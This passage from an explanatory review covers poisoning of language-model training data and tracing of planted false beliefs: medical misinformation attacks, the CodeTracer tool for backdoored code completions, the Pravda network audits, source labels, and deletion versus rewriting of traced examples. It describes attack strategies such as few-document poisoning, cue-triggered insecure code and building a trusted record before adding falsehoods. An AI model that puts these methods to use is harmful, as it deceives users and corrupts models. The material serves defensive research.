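The percentage may not be the best measure of the danger either. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) cites work by Souly and colleagues to argue that an attack needs surprisingly few documents, whatever the size of the model or dataset. If so, the same number of documents would be no less dangerous in a larger corpus, even though they would make up a smaller percentage of it.

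### Why the benchmarks missed the damage

TechSpot reports that the poisoned models scored about as well as the unpoisoned ones on all five medical benchmarks. An average over many subjects can hide a change in one of them. If 10 of a test's 1,000 questions concern the planted topic, and the poisoned model gets five more of them wrong, its score falls by half a percentage point.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a similar pattern with different facts. They trained existing models on false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained matching control models on true statements in the same positions. After the false training, one model's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell 4.4 percentage points, only 0.3 points more than its control's, a difference small enough to be chance. When the altered fact concerned the spleen, the score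 fell 8.0 points, 0.2 more than the control's. An auditor who compared the poisoned model only with the original might blame the falsehoods for damage that almost any further training would have done.

Direct questions revealed the altered fact much more clearly than a game that relied on it. After training on 1,000 false statements about each capital, eight models preferred the planted answer in 96 to 100 per cent of direct tests. Tian and Rizoiu then had the models play the game, in which a model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital is among four named cities, and a fixed rule uses the answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the planted capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for these models than for the control models.

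Planted answers were already in the minority on individual questions for the smallest model, so the rule's ability to correct a single wrong answer does not by itself explain the gap. A model can therefore assert a planted claim whenever someone asks for it and mostly not rely on it elsewhere. If a belief must hold across different wordings, the models only partly believed many of these planted claims.

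A model can answer a direct question correctly even though false training data has affected its other answers. After training on 500 false statements per capital, one small model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly, so an auditor who asked only that question would have cleared those 15 facts. Yet those cases produced 12 of the 18 games in which the pick changed from the true capital to the planted one. Two models trained on true statements differed in this way in only 1.5 games on average.

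### Checking the claim against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues tried to repair the poisoned models with better prompts and further training on instructions. Neither worked, so they built a check on the models' output.

The check uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. An algorithm picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares the phrases connecting them to the links in the graph. If a model writes that chelation therapy treats cancer and the graph has no such link, the algorithm can flag the sentence for review.

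In a simulation, the check caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content from poisoned models, according to NYU Langone. This figure is the check's sensitivity, which doesn't measure how often it flags sound answers. For example, if 70 of 1,000 answers were harmful, the check would catch about 64 of them. If it also flagged 10 per cent of the 930 sound answers, it would raise 93 false alarms, so most flagged answers would be sound.

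The graph also has to be accurate and current. TechSpot notes that even PubMed, the main database of medical research, contains treatments that better evidence has since replaced. A check built on old literature could approve an outdated treatment and flag its replacement.

The method tests claims without tracing their origin, so it needs no training data and works with any model. That makes it practical for a hospital using a commercial chatbot. But it can't distinguish a planted falsehood from an unintentional error, or identify which documents a developer should delete. Tracing is still useful after the graph has shown that a claim is false, because the same source may have taught the model other false claims that the graph doesn't cover.

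### How planted falsehoods differ from ordinary ones

Medical falsehoods are common in training text even when nobody plants them. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, searched public corpora for 12 disputed claims and used a language model to judge whether a sample of the matching documents supported each one. They estimated that 46,000 documents in Dolma, the corpus behind an early OLMo model, support a link between vaccines and autism. These are 31 per cent of the documents that take a side, so about 100,000 reject the link. The documents supporting disputed claims came mostly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles.

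The two claims with the highest share of support were that fluoridated water causes cancer and that magnet therapy relieves arthritis. Of the documents in Dolma that took a side, 61 per cent supported the first claim and 66 per cent supported the second. None of the three models with known training data denied either claim. Across the 12 claims, the models' endorsements followed the share of supporting documents more closely than the number of them. Twelve claims are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that a false belief can depend on a lack of rebuttals as well as on the pages that assert it. A list of influential or matching pages would show only the pages that assert the belief.

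A planted falsehood should be easier to trace, for three reasons. It usually comes from few documents, about 2,000 in the vaccine test, so a developer can remove all of them without losing much else. The documents serve one purpose and tend to resemble each other, so finding one helps the developer find the rest. And if the falsehood is new, no independent source supports it, so removing the planted documents should remove the belief.

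Several documents may each be enough to produce a planted belief, but all its sources are in one group, so deleting that group and retraining the model gives a clear test. To test the claim that vaccines cause autism in the same way, an auditor would have to delete tens of thousands of pages by unrelated authors, and would learn little about the effect of any one page.

The output alone can also suggest that training data was planted, if a model repeatedly makes a strange enough mistake. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which proposes a gradient method for tracing bad outputs, includes models fine-tuned on data that replaced Canada with Korea. The substitution succeeded in 78 to 80 per cent of tests on three poisoned models and in none on the clean versions.

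These advantages mostly disappear when the planted text repeats a common error. The smallest test in the New York experiment used vaccine misinformation, which was probably already common in web text. An attacker could exploit this by strengthening an existing myth instead of inventing a new one. Propaganda on the open web can likewise start as one organisation's work and appear to gain independent support as others repeat it.

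When a model repeats a real-world falsehood, it can also leave out the details an auditor would use to recognise it. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. After training, 15 of 36 answers included the claim of arson arrests, sometimes without the false number. The posts give the number as 183, but an auditor starting from an answer without it would not know to search for it.

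The same claim appeared in 3 of 36 answers after training on corrected posts and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. So one such answer does not prove that the model learned from the false posts.

### How CodeTracer works

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeTracer, built for programming assistants that suggest the next lines of a program. In the attacks it studies, planted files teach a model to suggest insecure code when a particular cue appears. The paper assumes that the developer learns of a bad suggestion from a user and still has the fine-tuning data, but kept no gradients from training.

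CodeTracer works in three stages:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, summarises the bad suggestion. The summary describes the security flaw, gives a simplified version of the code, and lists other ways of writing it.
2. A search compares the bad code $c$ with the functions $d_1,\dots,d_n$ in each training file $d$. An encoder $f$ converts each piece of code into a list of numbers, and the file's score is that of its closest function, $\max_i \cos\big(f(c),f(d_i)\big)$. The 500 files with the highest scores go to the last stage.
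3. The language model reads each of these files and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour as the summary.

Scoring each file by its closest function keeps harmless code elsewhere in the file from diluting the score. Scoring only the top ten tokens helped gradient methods in a similar way on invented facts. Without the summary, CodeTracer missed 31 to 51 per cent of the planted files in one set of tests.

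Gao and colleagues collected 1,080,606 Python files from GitHub, but the pool in the main tests was much smaller. It held 80,000 clean files and 20 planted ones, or 140 planted ones for one type of attack. They tested eight attacks on each of three security flaws:

| Security flaw | Planted files missed | Attack success before removal | Attack success after removal | Clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
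| Unsafe web-page templates | 0–3% | 17–72% | 0–2% | 26–52 |
| Web requests without identity checks | 0–2% | 23–89% | 0–3% | 25–72 |
| Servers open to every network | 0–2% | 23–85% | 0–2% | 28–69 |

Finding nearly all the planted files was important because an attack could still work with those that remained. In one attack, an older method missed 17 per cent of the planted files, and after the files it found were removed, the attack still succeeded 20 per cent of the time, down from 65 per cent. CodeTracer was also fairly robust against attackers who knew how it worked, missing at most 5 per cent of planted files in two such tests.

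CodeTracer searches for files whose content matches the output, so it finds support but does not measure influence. The removal test then shows that the flagged files, as a group, were necessary for the attack. This worked because the planted files were both the best matches and the cause. For an ordinary falsehood, a similar tool would return pages that make the claim, but the model might not have depended on them. For the falsehood about vaccines and autism, a shortlist of 500 would also leave out nearly all of the estimated 46,000 supporting documents.

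### The clean files it flagged

Gao and colleagues report false-positive rates that round to 0.00, but a low rate is almost inevitable because the shortlist limits CodeTracer to flagging at most 500 files. Even if it flagged 500, including all 20 planted files, its false-positive rate would be only 480 out of 80,000, or 0.6 per cent. In a further test with 8 million clean files, the rate would have rounded to zero however many shortlisted files the language model flagged.

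In the tests with 20 planted files, 56 to 78 per cent of the files CodeTracer flagged were clean. This hardly matters to a developer cleaning a dataset, who can easily spare 72 files out of 80,000. But an auditor using the flags to decide which authors to distrust would mostly suspect innocent people. Whether that is acceptable depends on the threshold for treating a source as poisoned.

Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* raises a related doubt about false positives. The three security flaws are common in ordinary code, so a low false-positive rate means little unless the clean files include similar code. A harder test would fill the pool with insecure code that programmers wrote by mistake. The article also points out that the same language model writes the summary and judges the files. Gao and colleagues tried five other models, including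 one from a different developer, and the share of missed files stayed at 4 per cent or less. Those tests did not measure how well the tool distinguishes planted flaws from accidental ones.

All of these tests began with an actual attack. Gao and colleagues deliberately left out bad suggestions with other causes, so their results don't show what CodeTracer would do with a bug that nobody planted. It might well flag a few dozen similar files, and a developer could wrongly conclude that there had been an attack.

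A language model can also give false medical answers without any false training document. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a 2026 study in which nine language models repeated false claims that appeared in hospital notes or social-media discussions in the prompt. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes inserting false facts by altering 1.1 per cent of a model's parameters while preserving its performance on other biomedical tasks. After either kind of failure, a search of the training data could still find pages that make the same claim, even though those pages did not cause the answer.

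## The Pravda network: a dispute over where chatbots' false claims come from

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots often repeated false claims from a network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda. NewsGuard did not have access to the chatbots' training data. In October 2025, four academics replied in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review* that chatbots rarely repeated such claims and cited the network mainly when better sources were scarce. Neither side tested whether the chatbots had learned the claims in training or found them by searching the web.

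### What the network publishes

The network began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard described its audit in Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. The full text, which the AI Incident Database reposted, gives a count of about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries in dozens of languages.

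The sites copy or translate almost all their material from Russian state media, officials and Telegram channels. The German site published more than 800,000 articles in three years, and 80 per cent of its sources were Telegram channels, according to an analysis by the broadcaster NDR described in Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*. Few people read the sites. One of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month.

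The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, is an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit. It found an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours and scaled that up to a year. It thinks the result is too low because its sample left out some of the most active sites. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that these millions of articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but the chatbots in their audit cited only 92 articles from the network.

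### NewsGuard's audit

NewsGuard chose 15 false claims from the 207 it had found on the network. It put each claim to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 151 (33.55 per cent) repeated the false claim, 217 (48.22 per cent) debunked it and 82 (18.22 per cent) did neither.

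One question was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots treated the ban as real and gave reasons for it, in many cases citing Pravda articles.

Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda article that made a false claim. At least 95 of the false answers had no such link, partly because two of the chatbots don't cite sources. Some answers with links were correct. For example, one chatbot denied that Trump had ordered the closure of a US military facility in Greece, but listed three Pravda articles that said he had. For the false answers without links, the only evidence that they came from Pravda is that Pravda had published the same claim.

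NewsGuard's later figures measure different things. In May 2025, chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24 per cent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). That figure includes answers that neither repeated nor debunked the claim, so the comparable figure for March is about 52 per cent. An August 2025 audit found a rate of 35 per cent, up from 18 per cent a year earlier, but it covered false news claims in general, not just the network's. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that chatbots had begun searching the web and declining fewer questions. In January 2026, the rate was over 28 per cent for 11 chatbots and 10 general news claims, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

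### The reply

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 with 13 prompts on 22 April 2025. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely followed Pravda stories too obscure for anyone to have debunked. The researchers entered each prompt four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

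Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported the false claim, 34 (8 per cent) cited Pravda sites, and four did both. All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites were responses to NewsGuard's prompts or the obscure ones, and none were responses to the widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, which are topics with so little reliable coverage that a search returns whatever else exists. They argue that if the network had successfully "groomed" the chatbots by flooding the web, its sites would turn up in answers to all kinds of prompts.

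The pattern is good evidence that competition from better sources matters. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because a flood of articles should have the most effect where there are few other sources. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, but doubt that this one does, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. However, the network would still fill some voids without targeting them.

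Data voids also explain the citations better than they explain the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, with an error rate of 13.5 per cent in each city, but nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Seventeen of the false answers had no Pravda link. In those cases, the chatbot may have learned the claim, found it elsewhere or guessed.

### Why the two rates differ

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
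|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 claims, 3 prompts each | 13 prompts, each entered 8 times per chatbot |
| Truth Social question | "Why did Zelensky ban…?" | "Did Zelensky ban…?" |
| What counts as false | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | Confirming the claim |
| False answers | 151 of 450 (33.6%) | 21 of 416 (5.0%) |
| Answers linking to Pravda | 56 of 450 (12.4%) | 34 of 416 (8.2%) |

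The rates of false answers differ by a factor of almost seven, but those of Pravda links by a factor of only 1.5. So most of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers worded the prompts, which chatbots they chose and how they scored the answers.

The wording of the prompts is probably the largest influence. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the false claim was true or tried to elicit it, and those 300 prompts could account for nearly all of the 151 false answers. But some neutral questions also drew false answers. When NewsGuard asked "Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump?", four chatbots said yes. In the reply, the neutral version of the Truth Social question produced no Pravda citations, according to the appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

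The choice of chatbots also affects the measured error rate. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, rates ranged from 10 per cent for Claude to 57 per cent for Inflection's Pi, Mezha reports. Alyukov and colleagues did not test Claude, Pi or Perplexity, which had the second-highest rate at 47 per cent.

Differences in scoring probably explain less of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting answers as false even when they flagged the claim as disinformation. Under NewsGuard's published rules, such answers count as debunks, but an answer that repeats the claim with only a note of caution counts as false. About ten answers in the reply presented Pravda's version as one side of "conflicting reports". Counting all of them as false would raise the rate only from 5 to about 7.5 per cent.

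The data voids may also have started to close between the two tests. By late April, anyone searching for these claims could find NewsGuard's own report debunking them. In November, the University of Technology Sydney published an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both the Truth Social and the Azov claims and linked to fact-checkers (UTS, 2025).

Later audits show that the result depends strongly on the topics. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) asked only about subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of their answers. Policy Genome, a Ukrainian initiative, asked about seven well-known Russian narratives, including one about who was responsible for the killings in Bucha. Western models were mostly accurate, according to 24 Канал's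 *Заставляют врать о войне*. None of these percentages measures how often ordinary users get false answers, because nobody knows how often they ask such questions.

### Learned or found by searching

A chatbot can repeat a Pravda claim because its model learned the claim in training, or because a web search added a page containing the claim to its prompt. In either case, the claim may have come from another outlet that published the same story.

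Sadeghi and Blachez did not separate these possibilities. They wrote that the network was infiltrating "retrieved data", meaning search results, but also described how it could saturate training data. Others reported the second as fact, as in Meduza's headline *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) cite the one-third figure as a reason for removing propaganda from their model's training data, although the audit doesn't show that removing the network's pages from training would change a model's answers. They also say that EU law obliges them to exclude the network's domains.

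An auditor could start by asking the same questions with web search switched off. If the chatbot still repeated a false claim, the claim could not have come from a live search. The auditor would also need a control question, such as why Zelensky banned an app that nobody has accused him of banning, because a model may accept a false premise it has never seen. Neither audit reports such a test.

Dates can also rule out training as the source of a claim. One chatbot supported the Azov claim by citing a Pravda article of 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its audit two weeks later, on 6 March. A developer could hardly have trained a model on the article and released it in that time, so the answer almost certainly came from a search. Older claims, such as the one about secret American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine, could have come from either training or search.

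Public web archives give some evidence about what chatbots learned in training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that Common Crawl held only 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024. The chatbots that NewsGuard tested a few months later therefore probably learned little from that site through Common Crawl, though their developers may have collected it themselves or used versions in other languages. By November 2025, the archive held about 40,000 of the site's pages, so newer models have had more chance to learn from it.

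An exact-match search like OLMoTrace's could show whether a developer kept the archived pages in a model's training data, but only if that data is published, and both audits tested only commercial chatbots.

### Copies of the same story

Even good evidence that a chatbot learned a false claim in training would not show whether the claim came from Pravda or from the outlets Pravda copies. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state media in FineWeb, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl. That is about 200 times the number of English Pravda pages DFRLab counted. The 8.26 million includes repeated copies and pages on every subject, but it suggests that a model that learned a Kremlin claim is more likely to have learned it from state media than from Pravda.

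There is better evidence that state media in general influence models through training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found Chinese state-coordinated media in open training corpora, ran training experiments, and then audited commercial models. One result, as Li and colleagues summarise it, was that further training on this material made models more favourable to the Chinese government. These studies don't show that the Pravda network had the same effect, but the network's critics could follow the same steps to test whether it did.

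Copies also complicate the search explanation. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". Six repeated the claim. Several linked to Pravda sites, according to Euronews (2025), but The Decoder shows Perplexity citing social media posts instead. The outlets also disagree about the story's origin. The Decoder attributes it to the Pravda network, while Euronews describes a fabricated report that imitated the Romanian news outlet Digi24.

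A developer could test the search explanation by blocking the network's sites and asking the chatbot the same question again. This works like counterfactual retraining but doesn't require training a new model. If the claim disappeared, the answer had depended on those sites. If it remained, the model might have learned the claim in training, or the search might have found another copy. Wikipedia could supply one, since DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages.

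### What similar wording can show

DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without chatbot training, had memorised a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about the supposed laboratories. Given the first sentence, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. This is strong evidence that it had trained on the text, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. But continuing a text is different from asserting its claims when asked, so the result isn't evidence that the model believes the article.

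The same test couldn't show whether Llama had learned from Pravda, because the model's knowledge ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. Llama could not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab takes this as a sign that the archived pages did not reach the model, but the failure doesn't prove much, because a model can train on a page without memorising it.

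A chatbot's answer rarely matches a source this closely, and a shared sentence could have come from either Pravda or the outlet it copied. An error that Pravda added in translation would be more informative. Suppose half of the answers based on the Pravda page repeated the error, but only one in 100 answers based on other pages did. Finding the error would then multiply the odds that Pravda was the source by 50. The error still wouldn't show whether the chatbot had learned the text in training or looked it up.

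Matching by name is even less reliable. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Common Crawl for 306 domains that he associated with the network and found almost 880,000 documents from 2020, two years before the network began. He concluded that the network had operated since at least 2013, but it is more likely that his list included unrelated sites. About two-thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have established news outlets with "Pravda" in their names. He estimated that only 2.68 per cent of the documents were hardcore propaganda.

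### When the path is unknown

If a chatbot's claim matches a Pravda article, the claim has circulated on an unreliable network, which is a good reason to check it, especially if no independent outlet reports it. The match alone doesn't show that the chatbot got the claim from Pravda, or that its model would repeat the claim without a search.

If an answer links to the article and repeats its details, the claim most likely came from a search. But a correct answer can also include a link, as with the base in Greece, and a chatbot may have used the article without linking to it. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) estimates that Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar leave about three relevant websites uncited in an average answer.

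The 33 per cent figure also isn't the chance that the answer is false. NewsGuard counted how often chatbots repeated claims it already knew to be false. The answer a user starts with may well be true, and the audit doesn't measure how often such answers are wrong.

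## Ways to discount a source in training: labels, deletion and rewriting

If users can't tell where a chatbot learned a claim, they can't discount it based on its source. A developer with provenance records can label each document with its source before training, so that the model can learn which sources to trust. After tracing a false belief to particular documents, the developer could also delete them, change their weight in training, or rewrite them.

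Researchers have tested labels on factual claims, but the main comparison of deletion and rewriting is about when a model should decline to answer. Tests of the newest tracing methods measure loss rather than belief.

### Learning which label to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model learns more from text with a label that has proved reliable. They gave aliases to 4,000 famous people and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The training text included definitions, such as one linking the alias "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two labels, which were random strings with no prior meaning.

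In the first stage, the model also trained on questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with these answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a reliable definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, xyz was a queen in the answers. An unreliable definition linked "abc" to Socrates, but in the answers abc had lived in the UK.

The second stage used new aliases and contained only definitions. A third of them had the reliable tag, a third the unreliable tag, and a third a tag the model had never seen. Nothing in this text showed whether a definition was right, so only a tag's record could lead the model to treat the definitions differently. The researchers then asked the model questions about the new aliases.

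The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag rather than the unreliable one, although its training loss was almost the same for both. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences small but significant. They ran the experiment 20 times with new tags and aliases, so no particular string can explain the result. The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

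In one control comparison, the model did better with the new tag than with the reliable one when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. They could not explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they trained it on both stages' text together. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a bad record reduces learning than that a good record increases it.

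The researchers also made the tags less consistent, so that the reliable tag was right 95 per cent of the time and the unreliable tag was wrong 95 per cent of the time. The model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag. An attacker could exploit this by publishing accurate articles for a while and then adding a false one. How much the model absorbs from a source depends on the source's agreement with other training text, not on its accuracy. The model might therefore discount a site that corrects a popular myth, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead a model in this way.

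Their tests give some support to an explanation they call gradient alignment. As in TracIn, a training step on a definition helps the model answer a question if their gradients point in similar directions. The first stage of training may bring the model to parameters where this happens more often for definitions with the reliable tag. Before the model had trained on the new definitions, those with the reliable tag had gradients more similar to those of their matching questions than other definitions did. Larger batches, which should weaken alignment, also weakened the effect, but this evidence is less clear because they made the model worse overall.

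It seems unlikely that the model stores each definition's tag and looks it up when answering, because a linear probe could not recover the tag from the model's activations in the standard version of the experiment. A label may therefore change how much a model learns from a document without leaving any trace of the source that an auditor could find.

### Credible names and implanted facts

Real documents have no reliability tags, but they have authors, institutions and a style. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models learn to represent the kind of source behind a text, and that this helps them separate truth from falsehood. In its experiments, models could tell true equations from false ones only when the training data contained a recognisable kind of truthful source.

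Slocum and colleagues tested whether credible sources strengthen a model's belief in an implanted false fact by rewriting the planted documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. These changes made no difference to how strongly the model believed the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Belief depended much more on whether the documents stated the claim plainly and agreed with one another.

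This is compatible with the tag experiment, where the tags had a record of marking true or false claims. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, whatever names they cited. A respected name may have little effect if the model never sees less respected sources get things wrong.

Warning a model after it has learned a plausible falsehood has little effect. Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, but belief in the implanted facts fell only slightly. Letting another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to 1,200 tokens before each answer did not consistently reduce belief either.

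They also trained linear probes to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Probes, like warnings, are therefore unlikely to help much in discounting invented news stories like those the Pravda network publishes.

### Marking a claim as false

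A developer who knows that a document is wrong could keep it and mark it as false. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes using fact-checked falsehoods, each marked as false and paired with a correction, for 5 to 10 per cent of the fine-tuning tokens. This is meant to teach the model to recognise the patterns of false claims as well as reject the particular examples.

The model may learn the claim but not the warning. In a small related experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". When they asked directly who an alias stood for, the model had learned the "is" statements better. But it showed no such advantage on questions about the person's life, such as which country they lived in.

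A model trained on a marked falsehood might therefore answer correctly when asked about the claim but still be influenced by it elsewhere, as happened with the unmarked falsehoods that Tian and Rizoiu tested. The "is not" experiment used single sentences about aliases, so it can't show how well a long correction would work. An auditor should test a marked claim's consequences as well as the claim itself.

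### Training a model to name its source

Labels could also help users discount a source themselves, if the model could report the labels. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model to answer a question and then name the document that supports the answer.

The researchers generated 100,000 documents of facts about invented people, such as where each person studied or worked. Each document had an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained the model on all the documents with their identifiers. They then fine-tuned it on half of the documents to answer questions with citations, and tested it on the other half.

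The position of the identifier made a large difference. With the identifier once at the beginning or end of a document, the model learned the facts but was poor at citing their sources. With the identifier after every sentence, the results were:

| Identifier | Correct answers | Right document named first, among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of surnames | 88.8% | 47.3% |
| Random eight-digit number | 95.9% | 39.8% |

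The model gave both the right answer and the right document for about 42 per cent of the questions with surname identifiers and 38 per cent with random ones. It is unlikely to have achieved this by guessing surname identifiers from the names in the questions, because its top ten citations for two people with the same surname overlapped very little.

Repeating the identifiers increased the number of training tokens by about 80 per cent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Another method added fewer tokens by putting the identifier once at the end of each document, and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. This worked reasonably well and harmed ordinary prediction less, but each answer took longer to generate. Both methods also required training on copies of each document with the sentences shuffled.

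The test was easier than a real audit because each fact came from exactly one document. On the web, many pages may state the same fact, and citing one of them would show that the page supports the fact, not that it influenced the model. The model also learns its citations in training, so they can be wrong. Even when the model answered correctly, a user who blamed the cited document would have blamed the wrong one more than half the time.

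A user mainly needs to know the publisher, so a developer could give all of a publisher's pages the same identifier. Khalifa and colleagues did not test this, but they found that documents with more facts were harder for the model to cite. A publisher's identifier might be harder still, because it would cover far more facts than any of theirs. To save money, they suggest labelling only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. That could help a model cite reliable sources, but it would not help users identify unreliable ones.

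### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting the same examples

If a developer has traced a belief to particular documents, the obvious response is to delete them. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues compared deleting a training example with doubling its weight and with rewriting the response it contains.

The researchers tested whether models decline to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They used four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters: OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on this behaviour. They selected 2.5 per cent of the examples from each end of the ranking, changed them and retrained the model with the data in the same order.

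Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight gave unstable results, sometimes the opposite of those predicted. Other weights didn't help. Rewriting the examples was much more effective. The models declined to answer more often when the researchers replaced the responses with refusals, and less often when they replaced them with answers. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples.

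They repeated the comparison on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives scores on WJB-Harmful, one of their tests, where higher scores are safer. The score without any changes was 0.792.

| Change to the examples | Predicted to increase refusal | Predicted to reduce refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Weight doubled | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
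| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Deleting examples from opposite ends of the ranking gave identical scores, which is a poor result for the influence estimates. Rewriting had large effects, but the table doesn't always show an advantage for tracing. When the new responses discouraged refusal, random examples worked almost as well as the best selected ones. Tracing made more difference on another test, HarmBench, where the score fell from 0.841 to 0.416 with the best selected examples and to 0.631 with random ones.

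Rewriting also had side effects. When the examples predicted to increase refusal were rewritten to encourage it, the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, fell from 0.516 to 0.252. In the tests of unanswerable questions, the effect of rewriting these examples often faded as training continued.

Rewriting an example changes what the model learns from it rather than how much weight it gets, so the method's success doesn't validate the influence estimates. Luo and colleagues used those estimates only to choose where to intervene.

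None of these tests concerned factual beliefs. Deletion worked better in the FTRACE removal test, which did concern them, and in CodeTracer's tests on insecure code. A likely reason for the difference is that many fine-tuning examples can teach a model when to decline, so deleting 2.5 per cent may make little difference.

The same problem can affect planted facts. Slocum and colleagues found that models usually began to believe a planted fact with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For the more plausible falsehoods, 10,000 were enough to produce strong belief on direct questions. If an attacker planted 40,000 such documents and a developer deleted three-quarters of them, the remaining 10,000 could still make the model believe the claim.

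Rewriting a factual document is also harder than replacing an answer with a refusal, because the developer has to know what is false in the document. In their bushfire experiment, Tian and Rizoiu used the correct figure of 24 people but kept the misleading wording about arrests, and the trained models still asserted that police had arrested people for arson. Correcting only the inflated number would therefore have left the main false claim in place.

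When it is uncertain whether a claim is true, a rewritten document could attribute the claim to its publisher instead of stating it as fact. Luo and colleagues did not test this kind of rewriting. A model might learn the claim without the attribution, just as it might learn a claim without the warning that it is false.

### Following influence through the training run

Poor influence estimates may be part of the reason why deletion worked badly. An ordinary influence function uses only the finished model, whereas trajectory-based methods follow the effect of a document through the later steps of training. If the model trains on document $z$ at step $t$ and finishes at step $T$, the estimated effect of leaving $z$ out of that step on the query loss is

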